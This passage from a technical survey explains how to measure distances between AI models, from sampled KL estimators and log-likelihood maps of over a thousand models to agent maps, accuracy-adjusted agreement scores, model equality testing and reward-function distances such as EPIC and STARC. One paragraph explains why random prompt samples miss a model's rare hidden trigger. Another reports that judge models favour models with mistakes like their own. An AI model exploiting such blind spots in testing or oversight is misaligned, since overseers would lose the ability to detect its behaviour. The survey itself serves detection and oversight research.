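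Two later papers dispute parts of the Aristotelian view. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper compares networks by their minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Better models agreed more on these links too, but the trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths. The paper concludes that models converge on relationships at every scale.

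Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that this is weaker evidence than it seems. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models' trees shared. The tree comparison therefore mostly measures neighbour overlap with $k=1$.

Shi and colleagues also challenge the correction for CKA. Correcting the maximum over all layers penalises networks whose activations spread over more directions, and in one family of language models it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they corrected CKA at a fixed layer, using the preprocessing of Huh and colleagues, the trend kept its original direction. Whether models converge on distances is therefore still open, and the answer depends partly on which layers people compare.

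The best-supported conclusion is that stronger vision and language models agree more on coarse groupings, at least among the models Huh and colleagues studied. Nobody has shown that they are approaching one common representation. Bangachev and colleagues offer a plausible reason. If networks recognise the same attributes of an object but weight them differently, inputs that share many attributes will be neighbours in every network, while the distances between them vary. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, find that the answers of models from different companies have grown more alike, but this could happen without their representations becoming more similar.

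## Comparing models by what they output

Two networks can give the same answers even if their internals differ, so anyone who mainly cares about behaviour can compare outputs directly. The measures they can use depend on their access to the models. Someone with a model's weights can compute the probability it gives to any text, while a customer of a commercial interface may see only the answers.

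### Estimating KL divergence from samples

A language model has too many possible answers to compute KL divergence by summing over all of them, so researchers estimate it. The simplest way to estimate $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is to draw answers from $Q$, compute $\ln(Q/P)$ for each, and average the results. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because individual log ratios can be negative or far larger than their mean.

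For example, the earlier update $Q_2$ raised the probability of catastrophic answers from 0.001 to 0.011. The true value of $\mathrm{KL}(Q_2\|P)$ is 0.0165 nats. The log ratio is 2.4 for a catastrophe and zero or slightly negative for every other answer, so its standard deviation is 0.25, about 15 times the true KL divergence. A sample of 100 answers has a one in three chance of containing no catastrophe, and the estimate will then almost certainly be negative, even though a KL divergence can't be. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 23,000 answers.

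John Schulman (2020), in the blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*, recommended a better estimator, which averages

$$\frac{P}{Q}-1-\ln\frac{P}{Q}$$

over answers drawn from $Q$. The extra part, $P/Q-1$, averages to zero as long as $Q$ can produce every answer that $P$ can, so the estimate is still correct on average. It is also never negative, and in this example it needs about 8,800 answers instead of 23,000. But it can be very noisy if $P$ often gives answers that $Q$ almost never gives.

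Access to both models' full next-token probabilities allows a still better estimate. By the chain rule, the KL divergence over a whole answer is a sum of next-token divergences, and each of these can be calculated exactly instead of estimated from the one token sampled. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proves that using these exact values never increases the variance of the estimate. Some noise remains because the later divergences depend on which earlier tokens the model sampled. The method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

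### Scoring the same texts under every model

Sampling takes a lot of computation when there are many models, because each one has to generate answers and every other model has to score them. For 1,000 models, that is about a million rounds of scoring. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having every model score the same fixed texts once, without generating anything.

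For each model $p_i$, they compute the log-likelihood $\ln p_i(x_s)$ of each of $N$ texts and subtract the model's own average. The result is a list of $N$ numbers, $\xi_{i1},\dots,\xi_{iN}$, which serves as the model's coordinates. The estimate is half the mean squared difference between two models' coordinates:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i\|p_j)\approx\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{s=1}^N(\xi_{is}-\xi_{js})^2$$

It may seem odd that a variance can stand in for KL divergence, which is an average. To see why it can, suppose the texts come from a distribution $p_0$ that both models approximate well, so that $d_i=\ln(p_i/p_0)$ and $d_j=\ln(p_j/p_0)$ are small. The probabilities in $p_i$ add up to 1, so the average of $e^{d_i}$ under $p_0$ is exactly 1. Expanding the exponential to second order gives $\mathbb{E}_0[d_i]\approx-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_0[d_i^2]$, and the same holds for $d_j$. Then

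$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i\|p_j)=\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{d_i}(d_i-d_j)\big]\approx\mathbb{E}_0[d_i-d_j]+\mathbb{E}_0\big[d_i(d_i-d_j)\big]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_0\big[(d_i-d_j)^2\big]$$

with an error of third order. Since $p_0$ cancels in $d_i-d_j$, nobody has to know what it is. Subtracting each model's average changes the result only at fourth order, and it removes any constant advantage, such as a higher likelihood on every text because the model saw similar texts in training.

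Like the approximation that connected KL divergence to the Fisher metric, this one only works for small differences. If the texts come from the reference $P$, the estimated divergence between $Q_1$ and $P$ is 0.0205 nats, within 10% of the true 0.0226. The estimate for $Q_2$ is 0.0030, less than a fifth of the true 0.0165. If the texts come from $Q_2$ instead, its estimate rises to 0.032, almost twice the true value. A sample of 1,000 texts from $P$ also has a 37% chance of containing no catastrophe, which would reduce the estimate for $Q_2$ to about 0.0001.

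Real models are usually much further apart than this, because small differences at each token add up over a passage. The passages here were up to 1,024 bytes long and came from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. At an estimated 100 nats, the log ratio between two models has a standard deviation of about 14, which is a factor of more than a million in probability. The ten nearest neighbours of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, are between 0.003 and 222 nats away. Only the nearest, apparently a re-upload of the same model, is close enough for the derivation to apply. CodeGemma 2B, a coding model, is 1,655 nats from its nearest neighbour, or about 2.5 bits per byte. That is hard to believe as a literal KL divergence, because good language models need only around 1 bit per byte to encode ordinary text.

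### What the map of 1,018 models looks like

The coordinates may still rank pairs of models correctly even when the values are wrong. The team applied the method to 1,018 open models, nearly all with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, using 10,000 passages. Scoring took about ten minutes per 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. On a two-dimensional map of the results, models of the same family formed clusters, and so did coding models from different developers. Nine of the ten nearest neighbours of Llama 3 8B have Llama 3 in their names.

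A linear regression on the coordinates, trained on some of the models, also predicted the others' average score on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.976. The team acknowledges that this is less impressive than it sounds, because fine-tuned versions of the same base model can be in both the training and the test group.

In another experiment, the team made 36 models by averaging the weights of three related models, Llama 2 7B, its chat version and Vicuna, in different proportions. The models formed a grid in weight space and a smoothly bent grid on the map, so for closely related models, small changes in weights gave small changes in output. This is consistent with the earlier result about renumbered neurons, because the three original models share the same base and their neurons already correspond.

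### Extending the map to prompts and agents

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) replaces the probability of a text with the probability of a fixed response given its prompt, because people use language models mostly to answer prompts. The same derivation then gives an approximation of the KL divergence between two models' response distributions, averaged over prompts. The paper maps 552 models using 10,000 prompt–response pairs from Tulu 3, an open dataset for training assistants.

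The new version can also compare a model with itself under a different prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" and repeating the prompt each moved models systematically. Doing both moved a model by roughly the sum of the two separate shifts, with a median relative error of 6%.

The paper also shows that, for a fixed total number of responses, using one response for each of many prompts gives a less noisy estimate than using several responses for each of fewer prompts, because responses to the same prompt share whatever is unusual about it. The log ratio between two models varies among responses to the same prompt, and its average varies from prompt to prompt. However, one response per prompt isn't enough to separate these two sources of variance. The variance between prompts is negligible for nearly identical models, but it may inflate the estimate for models that are far apart.

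*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) extends the method to agents, which take a series of actions and observe the results. It defines an agent as a language model plus its harness, the software that manages its history and planning. Every agent scores the actions in the same set of recorded runs. The environment's randomness is the same for all agents, so it cancels out of the comparison.

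Unlike a fixed text, a recorded run may not suit every agent being compared, because an agent's actions determine which situations it meets next. The recorded runs may contain situations that an agent would never reach, and omit ones that it would. Fujikawa and colleagues prove error bounds for two versions of the distance. The step version squares the difference between two agents' log-likelihoods at each action, while the trajectory version adds up the differences over a whole run before squaring. In a run of $T$ steps, the error bound grows in proportion to $T$ for the step version and $T^2$ for the trajectory version, because squaring a sum also multiplies the differences at different steps together. Both bounds are useful only for agents that are very similar.

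The table shows how well the various map distances agreed with other estimates of KL divergence.

| What the models scored | Compared with | Models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of each text | exact next-token KL, added up over the text | 2 | correlation 0.89 across texts |
| Whole texts | a proxy computed from token log-likelihoods | 287 | correlation 0.90 across pairs |
| Responses to prompts | KL from sampled responses | 8 | rank correlation 0.94 |
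| Responses to prompts | KL from sampled responses | 24 | rank correlation 0.83 |
| Agents' actions, step version | KL from running the agents | 8 | correlation 0.90, rank correlation 0.95 |
| Agents' actions, trajectory version | KL from running the agents | 8 | correlation 0.86, rank correlation 0.94 |

The second row is the weakest evidence, since both quantities come from the same kind of log-likelihood. The agent results are more convincing because the team ran all eight agents on 988 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores, and had each agent score the others' runs. Still, eight agents give only 28 pairs, and the pairs aren't independent because each agent appears in seven of them.

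The estimates match the measured KL divergences far better in rank than in value. The step version overestimated the measured divergence by a median factor of 7.5, and the trajectory version by a factor of 74. Fujikawa and colleagues therefore use the distances only to rank pairs. A developer can reasonably conclude from such a map that one agent is nearer to a reference than another, at least when the gap is large, but shouldn't put a distance from the map into Pinsker's inequality and treat the result as a guarantee.

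The map reflects some real behaviour. On one ALFWorld task, four of the five nearest neighbours of Gemma 4 31B took the same short route it did, while three of the five models closest to it in size took longer ones. Across 100 models, the success rates of a model's neighbours predicted its own ALFWorld success rate with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from size. But the same coordinates predicted success poorly on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, where the correlation was 0.28 using neighbours and 0.64 using size.

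### Comparing answers by their meaning

All these methods need the probability a model gives to a chosen text, which many commercial providers don't reveal. Qiao and colleagues compared 32 models from six families using only their answers. Each model answered the same 10,000 prompts once. The prompts came from 13 public benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and programming. An embedding model then turned each answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, with the aim of giving similar lists to answers with similar meanings.

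The team built three distances from these lists. The first is the straight-line distance between two models' embedded answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. It is a pseudometric on the recorded answers. If the models sample their answers at random, even two sets of answers from the same model will usually be some distance apart.

The second measure starts with 10,000 distances for each pair of models, one for each prompt. It finds the weighted combination of these distances that varies most from pair to pair and uses it as the pair's score. This score summarizes the main pattern of disagreement and need not satisfy the axioms of a metric.

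The third is the *Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy*, which compares the internal shapes of two clouds of answers. Let $C[a,b]$ be the dissimilarity between one model's answers to prompts $a$ and $b$, and let $C'$ be the same table for the other model. The discrepancy is

$$\min_\pi\sum_{a,b,c,d}\big(C[a,b]-C'[c,d]\big)^2\,\pi_{ac}\,\pi_{bd}$$

where $\pi$ matches the first model's answers to the second model's, giving every answer equal total weight. As with the Wasserstein distance, we choose the cheapest matching. The difference is that Gromov–Wasserstein never compares an answer from one model directly with an answer from the other, so it would work even if the two sets of embeddings came from different encoders.

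This flexibility makes it a poor measure of whether two models agree. Suppose one model answers yes to half of a set of questions and no to the rest, and a second model gives the opposite answer to each one. Both clouds consist of two equal-sized clumps the same distance apart, so the discrepancy is zero even though the models disagree on every question. The first distance would detect the disagreement because it matches each answer to its prompt.

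| Distance | Models whose nearest neighbour is in the same family | Rank correlation with the first distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | 21 of 32 | 1 |
| Main pattern of disagreement | 17 of 32 | 0.92 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 14 of 32 | 0.77 |

If nearest neighbours were random, about 5 of the 32 would be in the same family, so all three distances reflect family resemblance. The team also kept a separate embedding for each token and compared answers by maximum mean discrepancy, which had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the first distance. Repeating the first distance with three other embedding models gave rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original, and GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 72B were the two outliers with all four. So the ordering doesn't depend much on which of these four embedding models is used.

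Later models tended to be closer to models from other families. The correlation between a model's release date and its average distance from other families was −0.52, and it ranged from −0.52 to −0.55 with the other encoders. Qiao and colleagues call this descriptive evidence of growing similarity and don't claim to know its cause. They also caution that each model gave only one answer per prompt, that absolute distances depend on the prompts, encoder and sampling settings, and that similar models can be wrong in similar ways.

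The correlation also calls for caution because one model could account for much of it. GPT-2, from 2019, is by far the oldest of the 32 models and the furthest from the others. Most of the prompts also have a correct answer, so as models improve, they will agree more often simply because they are right more often.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

We can correct for that second problem. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of questions. A corrected score measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the most it could:

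$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from the two models' accuracies alone. If the two models agree on 90% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.44. Two models that are each 60% accurate would agree on 52% by chance, so if they agree on 76%, $\kappa$ is 0.50. The second pair agrees less often but is more similar after adjusting for accuracy.

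*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends this score to multiple-choice questions. Older versions count any two wrong answers as agreement, but the new one requires the models to choose the same wrong option. It also uses the models' probabilities, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average chance that both would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random. Because two random draws can differ, a model that is unsure of its answers scores below 1 even against an exact copy of itself, so $1-\kappa$ isn't a metric or a pseudometric.

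The team found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so rising accuracy doesn't fully explain why models agree more. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Developers who use one model to check another therefore have reason to want a large distance between the two, because a checker that makes the same mistakes will miss them.

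### Checking which model an interface serves

Some comparisons only test whether two models are the same. A company that rents out access to an open model might save money by storing the weights less precisely, or might serve a different model altogether. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check for this with a *two-sample test*. A customer collects answers from the company's interface, generates answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would produce.

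Maximum mean discrepancy can measure the gap between two models' answers, using a simple kernel that compares two answers position by position. To find out how large a gap chance can produce, a tester can pool the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two groups many times, and recompute the discrepancy each time. If the real gap exceeds 95% of the random ones, the tester rejects the claim that the models are the same. When the models are in fact the same, the test wrongly rejects that claim about 5% of the time.

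With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across a range of alterations. In the summer of 2024, the team ran it on 31 commercial services offering four Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 had a different distribution from those of Meta's released weights.

A significant result doesn't show whether the change is harmful, since even a small difference in sampling settings could cause one. A non-significant result is even easier to misread, because the test may have used too few answers or the wrong prompts to detect a difference.

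### How the choice of prompts limits every output distance

Every distance in this section depends on a set of prompts or texts. The 2025 map would change with a different collection, so its creators suggest adding more code when comparing coding models. That is sensible if you already know what kind of difference you're looking for.

A random sample of prompts will almost certainly miss model B's one-in-a-million trigger. Even if a sample of 10,000 prompts included it, an average distance would give it a weight of only 1/10,000. Distances between log-likelihood vectors square the differences, so one very large difference could stand out. But the 2025 team raised the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods to a common floor so that a few extreme values wouldn't dominate the distances, and this could shrink the difference that would reveal the trigger.

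Qiao and colleagues found that one pattern accounted for 63% of the prompt-to-prompt variance in their token-level distances, and they suggest that a smaller set of prompts might be enough for diagnosis. A smaller set would probably capture the usual differences between models, but it would be even less likely to contain a rare trigger.

Knowing how well two models learned from their training data doesn't remove the problem either. Qiao and colleagues prove that the average total variation between two models' answers is at most

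$$\eta+\sqrt{\tfrac12\kappa_1\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\tfrac12\kappa_2\varepsilon_2}$$

where $\eta$ is the average total variation between the distributions that the two models were trained to imitate, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the average KL divergences by which they fall short of those targets. Each $\kappa$ (unrelated to the agreement score) is the largest factor by which any prompt is more common in use than it was in training. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 nats and $\kappa$ is 1, a model adds at most 0.1 to the total. If some prompt is 100 times as common in use as in training, the limit is 1, and the bound no longer rules anything out.

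A finite test can only limit how common a difference is. If a test detects every difference on the prompts it uses, and finds none on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real traffic, we can be 95% confident that the models differ on at most about 0.03% of that traffic. For a service that receives a billion prompts a day, that could still be 300,000 prompts a day. Benchmark questions don't support even this conclusion, because they aren't a random sample of real traffic.

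## Distances between reward functions

We can compare reward functions to see what models would pursue in new situations, since comparing outputs only shows what they do on test prompts. Many developers now learn a reward function from human feedback instead of writing it by hand, so they need to know how far the learned function is from the one they intended.

The usual way to check a learned reward function is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain that the policy may behave badly because training failed, even if the reward function is right, and may behave well even if it is wrong. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the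 user's least favourite. Comparing the learned function directly with the correct one would reveal this error before deployment, but subtracting one set of rewards from the other isn't enough.

### Reward functions that rank all policies alike

Suppose an agent is always in the same situation and has three possible actions. Three reward functions score the actions as follows:

$$R_1=(0,\,1,\,2),\qquad R_2=(10,\,12,\,14),\qquad R_3=(0.02,\,0.01,\,0)$$

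$R_1$ and $R_2$ rank all random mixtures of the three actions in the same order, because both give the third action the highest reward, the first the lowest, and the second a reward exactly halfway between. $R_3$ reverses the ranking of the three actions. Yet $R_1$ is much closer in Euclidean distance to $R_3$ (about 2.2) than to $R_2$ (about 19.1).

With many states, the reward $R(s,a,s')$ can depend on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The value $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Three kinds of change never affect how a reward function ranks policies by value:

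- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and only a doorway has a potential, of 10. Stepping into the doorway earns a bonus of 9. Stepping out again costs 10, which one step of discounting reduces to 9, so the detour gains nothing. Over a long run, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect.
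- *Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for different results of the same action but keeps their average. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, paying 0 for one room and 10 for the other is worth the same as paying 5 for both.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that, in a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Adding a constant to every reward, as in the step from $R_1$ to $R_2$, is potential shaping with the same potential in every state.

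Redistribution is safe only while the environment stays the same. If the first room becomes nine times as likely as the second, rewards of 0 and 10 average 1, while a reward of 5 in both rooms still averages 5. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that if we add anything other than potential shaping to the rewards, there is some reward function and some environment for which no previously optimal policy remains optimal. Someone who doesn't know the environment can therefore safely ignore only scaling and potential shaping.

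### Centring, normalising and regret

We can fix the three-action comparison by subtracting each function's average score from all its scores, then dividing the resulting list by its Euclidean length. $R_1$ and $R_2$ both become $(-1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, and $R_3$ becomes $(1,0,-1)/\sqrt2$. The Euclidean distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is now 0, and the distance between $R_1$ and $R_3$ is 2, the largest possible value. Half of this distance is the *Pearson distance*, which equals $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two lists of scores, and also $\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the centred lists.

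To interpret distances between the extremes, we need *regret*, which is the value lost under one reward function when a policy is chosen using another. We can measure it for a policy that is optimal under the other function, or for the worst change of policy that doesn't reduce value under the other function. The table gives both as a share of the gap between the best and worst values possible under $R_1$. It includes a fourth function, $R_4=(1,0,2)$, which ranks the best action first but swaps the other two, like the learned function that ranked A, C, B.

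| Compared with $R_1$ | Raw distance | Pearson distance | Angle | Regret of the optimal policy | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_2=(10,12,14)$ | 19.1 | 0 | 0° | 0% | 0% |
| $R_4=(1,0,2)$ | 1.4 | 0.5 | 60° | 0% | 75% |
| $R_3=(0.02,0.01,0)$ | 2.2 | 1 | 180° | 100% | 100% |

An agent that fully optimises $R_4$ takes the third action, which is also best under $R_1$. But $R_4$ gives equal value to always taking the first action and to tossing a coin between the other two. Under $R_1$, these policies are worth 0 and 1.5, so switching from the coin toss to the first action loses 75% of the range. Measuring only the optimal policy's regret would miss this loss, which matters because training often stops short of the optimum.

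### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues extended this procedure to many states with a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The first step is canonicalisation, which removes potential shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random from distributions that the user chooses. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$ and adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers both the reward for a step out of $s$ and the average reward for leaving $s$, and the two changes cancel. The last term removes any leftover constant.

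The second step takes the Pearson distance between the two canonicalised functions over a *coverage distribution*, which sets the weight of each transition. The result is a pseudometric that ranges from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by scaling and shaping. With a single state, canonicalisation just subtracts the average, so the Pearson distances in the table are also EPIC distances.

None of this requires any knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. Gleave and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, the regret under $R$ of the optimal policy for $\hat R$ is at most

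$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

Here $K$ is the largest factor by which either function's optimal policy, at any time step, makes some transition more often than the coverage distribution does. The bound is strong in principle because it covers untested environments, but $K$ can be very large in practice. With 100 states, four actions and uniform coverage, it can reach 40,000. Regret can never exceed twice the largest single reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so if $\|R\|_2$ is about as large as that reward, the bound in this example gives no information unless the EPIC distance is below about 0.000003.

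No matching lower bound can hold in every environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the environment sends the agent to a random state whatever the agent does, and the reward depends only on the states, then all policies are equally good and regret is zero for every pair of reward functions.

### DARD and the problem of impossible transitions

EPIC draws the two states of a transition independently, so it uses rewards for transitions that can never happen. This is reasonable for a hand-written reward function, whose rewards someone chose deliberately, but it is a problem for a learned one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No training data would contain this, so the learned reward for it is probably arbitrary.

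Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw plausible next states:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. DARD still removes potential shaping and again computes a Pearson distance as the final step. In simulations of several agents navigating together and of a robotic arm, DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards significantly better than EPIC did.

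DARD still uses some impossible transitions. Its last term includes rewards for moving from $S'$ to $S''$, but $S''$ is a neighbour of $s'$ and may not be a neighbour of $S'$. For example, if a robot in a hallway can enter either the kitchen or the bathroom, the formula may include the reward for stepping straight from the kitchen into the bathtub. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this and found it caused little error in practice.

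*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises the more basic concern that DARD's canonicalised reward function generally differs from the original by more than potential shaping, so the two might not even rank policies the same way. Wulfe and colleagues also did not prove a regret bound, which leaves open whether a small DARD distance guarantees anything.

### STARC and its two-sided bound

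Skalse and colleagues took the theorem about policy rankings as their starting point and removed all three harmless changes. Their family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), has three steps:

1. Canonicalise both functions with a linear map that removes potential shaping and redistribution over next states, and nothing else.
2. Normalise each result by dividing it by its length, under any norm (a measure of length). This removes positive scaling.
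3. Measure the distance between the normalised functions with any norm, or with anything bilipschitz equivalent to one, such as the angle between them.

The most practical canonicalisation is *value-adjusted levelling* (VAL):

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

$S'$ is now a state that actually follows from taking action $a$ in $s$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected future reward from $s$ under a fixed policy $\pi$, such as choosing actions at random. Averaging over $S'$ removes the effect of redistribution. Potential shaping by $\Phi$ lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, so the value terms cancel the shaping. With a single state and a policy that chooses uniformly at random, VAL subtracts the average reward, just as EPIC does.

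Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance $d$ bounds worst-case regret from both sides. Unless $R$ gives every policy the same value,

$$L\,d(R,\hat R)\;\le\;\max_{\hat J(\pi_2)\ge\hat J(\pi_1)}\frac{J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)}\;\le\;U\,d(R,\hat R)$$

The maximum is over all pairs of policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ where $\pi_2$ scores at least as high as $\pi_1$ under $\hat R$. The positive constants $L$ and $U$ depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the two reward functions.

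The upper bound comes from adding up the differences on each transition. If two standardised functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every transition, the values they give to any policy differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. So if switching policies doesn't lower value under one function, it lowers value by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ under the other.

The lower bound is easiest to see geometrically. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the expected discounted number of times it makes each transition. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that transition, so each reward function gives a direction in which value increases. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a ball fits inside it. If the directions of $R$ and $\hat R$ differ by an angle $\theta$ of up to 90°, the ball has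 two opposite points that have equal value under $\hat R$ but whose values under $R$ differ in proportion to $\sin\theta$ and to the width of the ball.

If we first project both reward functions onto the space that the policies occupy, any STARC distance is bilipschitz equivalent to the angle between them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the same angle to study the over-optimisation of an imperfect reward. If the angle between the true reward and its substitute is at most $\theta$, any policy change whose direction is within $90°-\theta$ of the substitute's direction also increases value under the true reward.

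A distance that satisfies the two-sided bound is unique up to bilipschitz equivalence. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ both satisfy the bound, then $L_1d_1$ is at most the worst-case regret, which is at most $U_2d_2$, so $d_1\le(U_2/L_1)\,d_2$. Swapping the two distances in this argument bounds $d_2$ by a constant multiple of $d_1$. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure distance between reward functions.

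### The case against EPIC, and for it

EPIC satisfies neither half of the STARC bound. Suppose a reward function gives an agent 1 for pressing a left button and −1 for pressing a right one. After each press, the agent also gets 100 if a fair coin lands heads and −100 if it lands tails. A second reward function gives the same coin rewards but swaps the button rewards. No policy can influence the coin, so the two functions rank all policies in opposite orders. But with uniform sampling, the EPIC distance between them is only 0.01, because the coin rewards dominate both functions.

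This doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues' regret bound. Their bound is proportional to the size of the rewards, which here includes the coin payments, while STARC's is proportional to the gap between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues argue that this gap is the relevant comparison, since a loss is serious if it is most of what the agent could have gained.

The EPIC distance can also be large between reward functions that rank policies identically. Suppose there are two states, and one action in the first state earns 1 if the agent stays there and 0.01 if it moves. A second function swaps these two rewards, and everything else earns 0 under both. Under either function, a policy is better the more often it takes that action in the first state, so the rankings match whatever the transition probabilities are. With two actions, uniform sampling and a discount factor of 0.9,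 the EPIC distance is about 0.76, more than the 0.71 between two uncorrelated functions.

These examples make STARC the better choice in a known environment. A defender of EPIC could reply that the agent may one day learn to control the coin, and then the rewards on which the two functions agree would matter most. Skalse and colleagues suggest computing STARC in the environment where the agent will work. This is good advice for a factory robot, but it doesn't help when no one can predict where the agent will end up. EPIC's bound still applies in that case, although it is loose.

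### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distance measures in 192 random environments, each with 32 states and four actions. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. Many of the functions were blends of two random ones, so that some pairs would be close. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between distance and regret.

| Canonicalisation | Euclidean, not normalised | Euclidean, normalised | Best combination of norms |
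|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.122 | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.125 | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.123 | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.146 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The middle column contains the original versions of EPIC and DARD, and STARC clearly beats both. Its lead shrinks when each method uses its best norms, and the measure with the highest score ignores redistribution, so it isn't a STARC distance. These are the best results from many combinations, so small differences between them mean little. STARC's more convincing advantage is that it depends less on choosing the right norms. With normalisation, its correlation never fell below 0.70, while EPIC's canonicalisation fell to 0.05 with a bad combination. Normalisation mattered most, and canonicalising without it gave worse results than doing neither.

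The experiment measured the regret of optimal policies, not the worst-case regret in the theorem. It therefore supports using STARC to predict regret in practice but doesn't test how tight the bounds are.

A second test used Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that tries to touch a target. The team estimated a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 2, between the standard reward function and four others. Sampling noise inflated the small distances. A function that differed only by potential shaping came out at 0.90, although its true distance is 0. A function with a second, less important target came out at 1.26, a random function at 1.38, and the exact opposite of the original at 1.71. The estimates put the functions in the right order but are too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

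### Sparse data

All of these distances are harder to estimate from real data when most transitions are missing. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates this with a 10-by-10 grid. With four actions, there are 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but fewer than 400 can occur if the agent can only move to adjacent squares. A short period of data collection can capture even fewer.

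EPIC's canonicalisation removes shaping completely only if the starting states and next states in its averages have the same distribution. In a sparse sample, these distributions may differ, which leaves some shaping in place. DARD uses more realistic transitions but is still sensitive to missing ones. Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds more averages to the canonicalisation to handle samples with different distributions.

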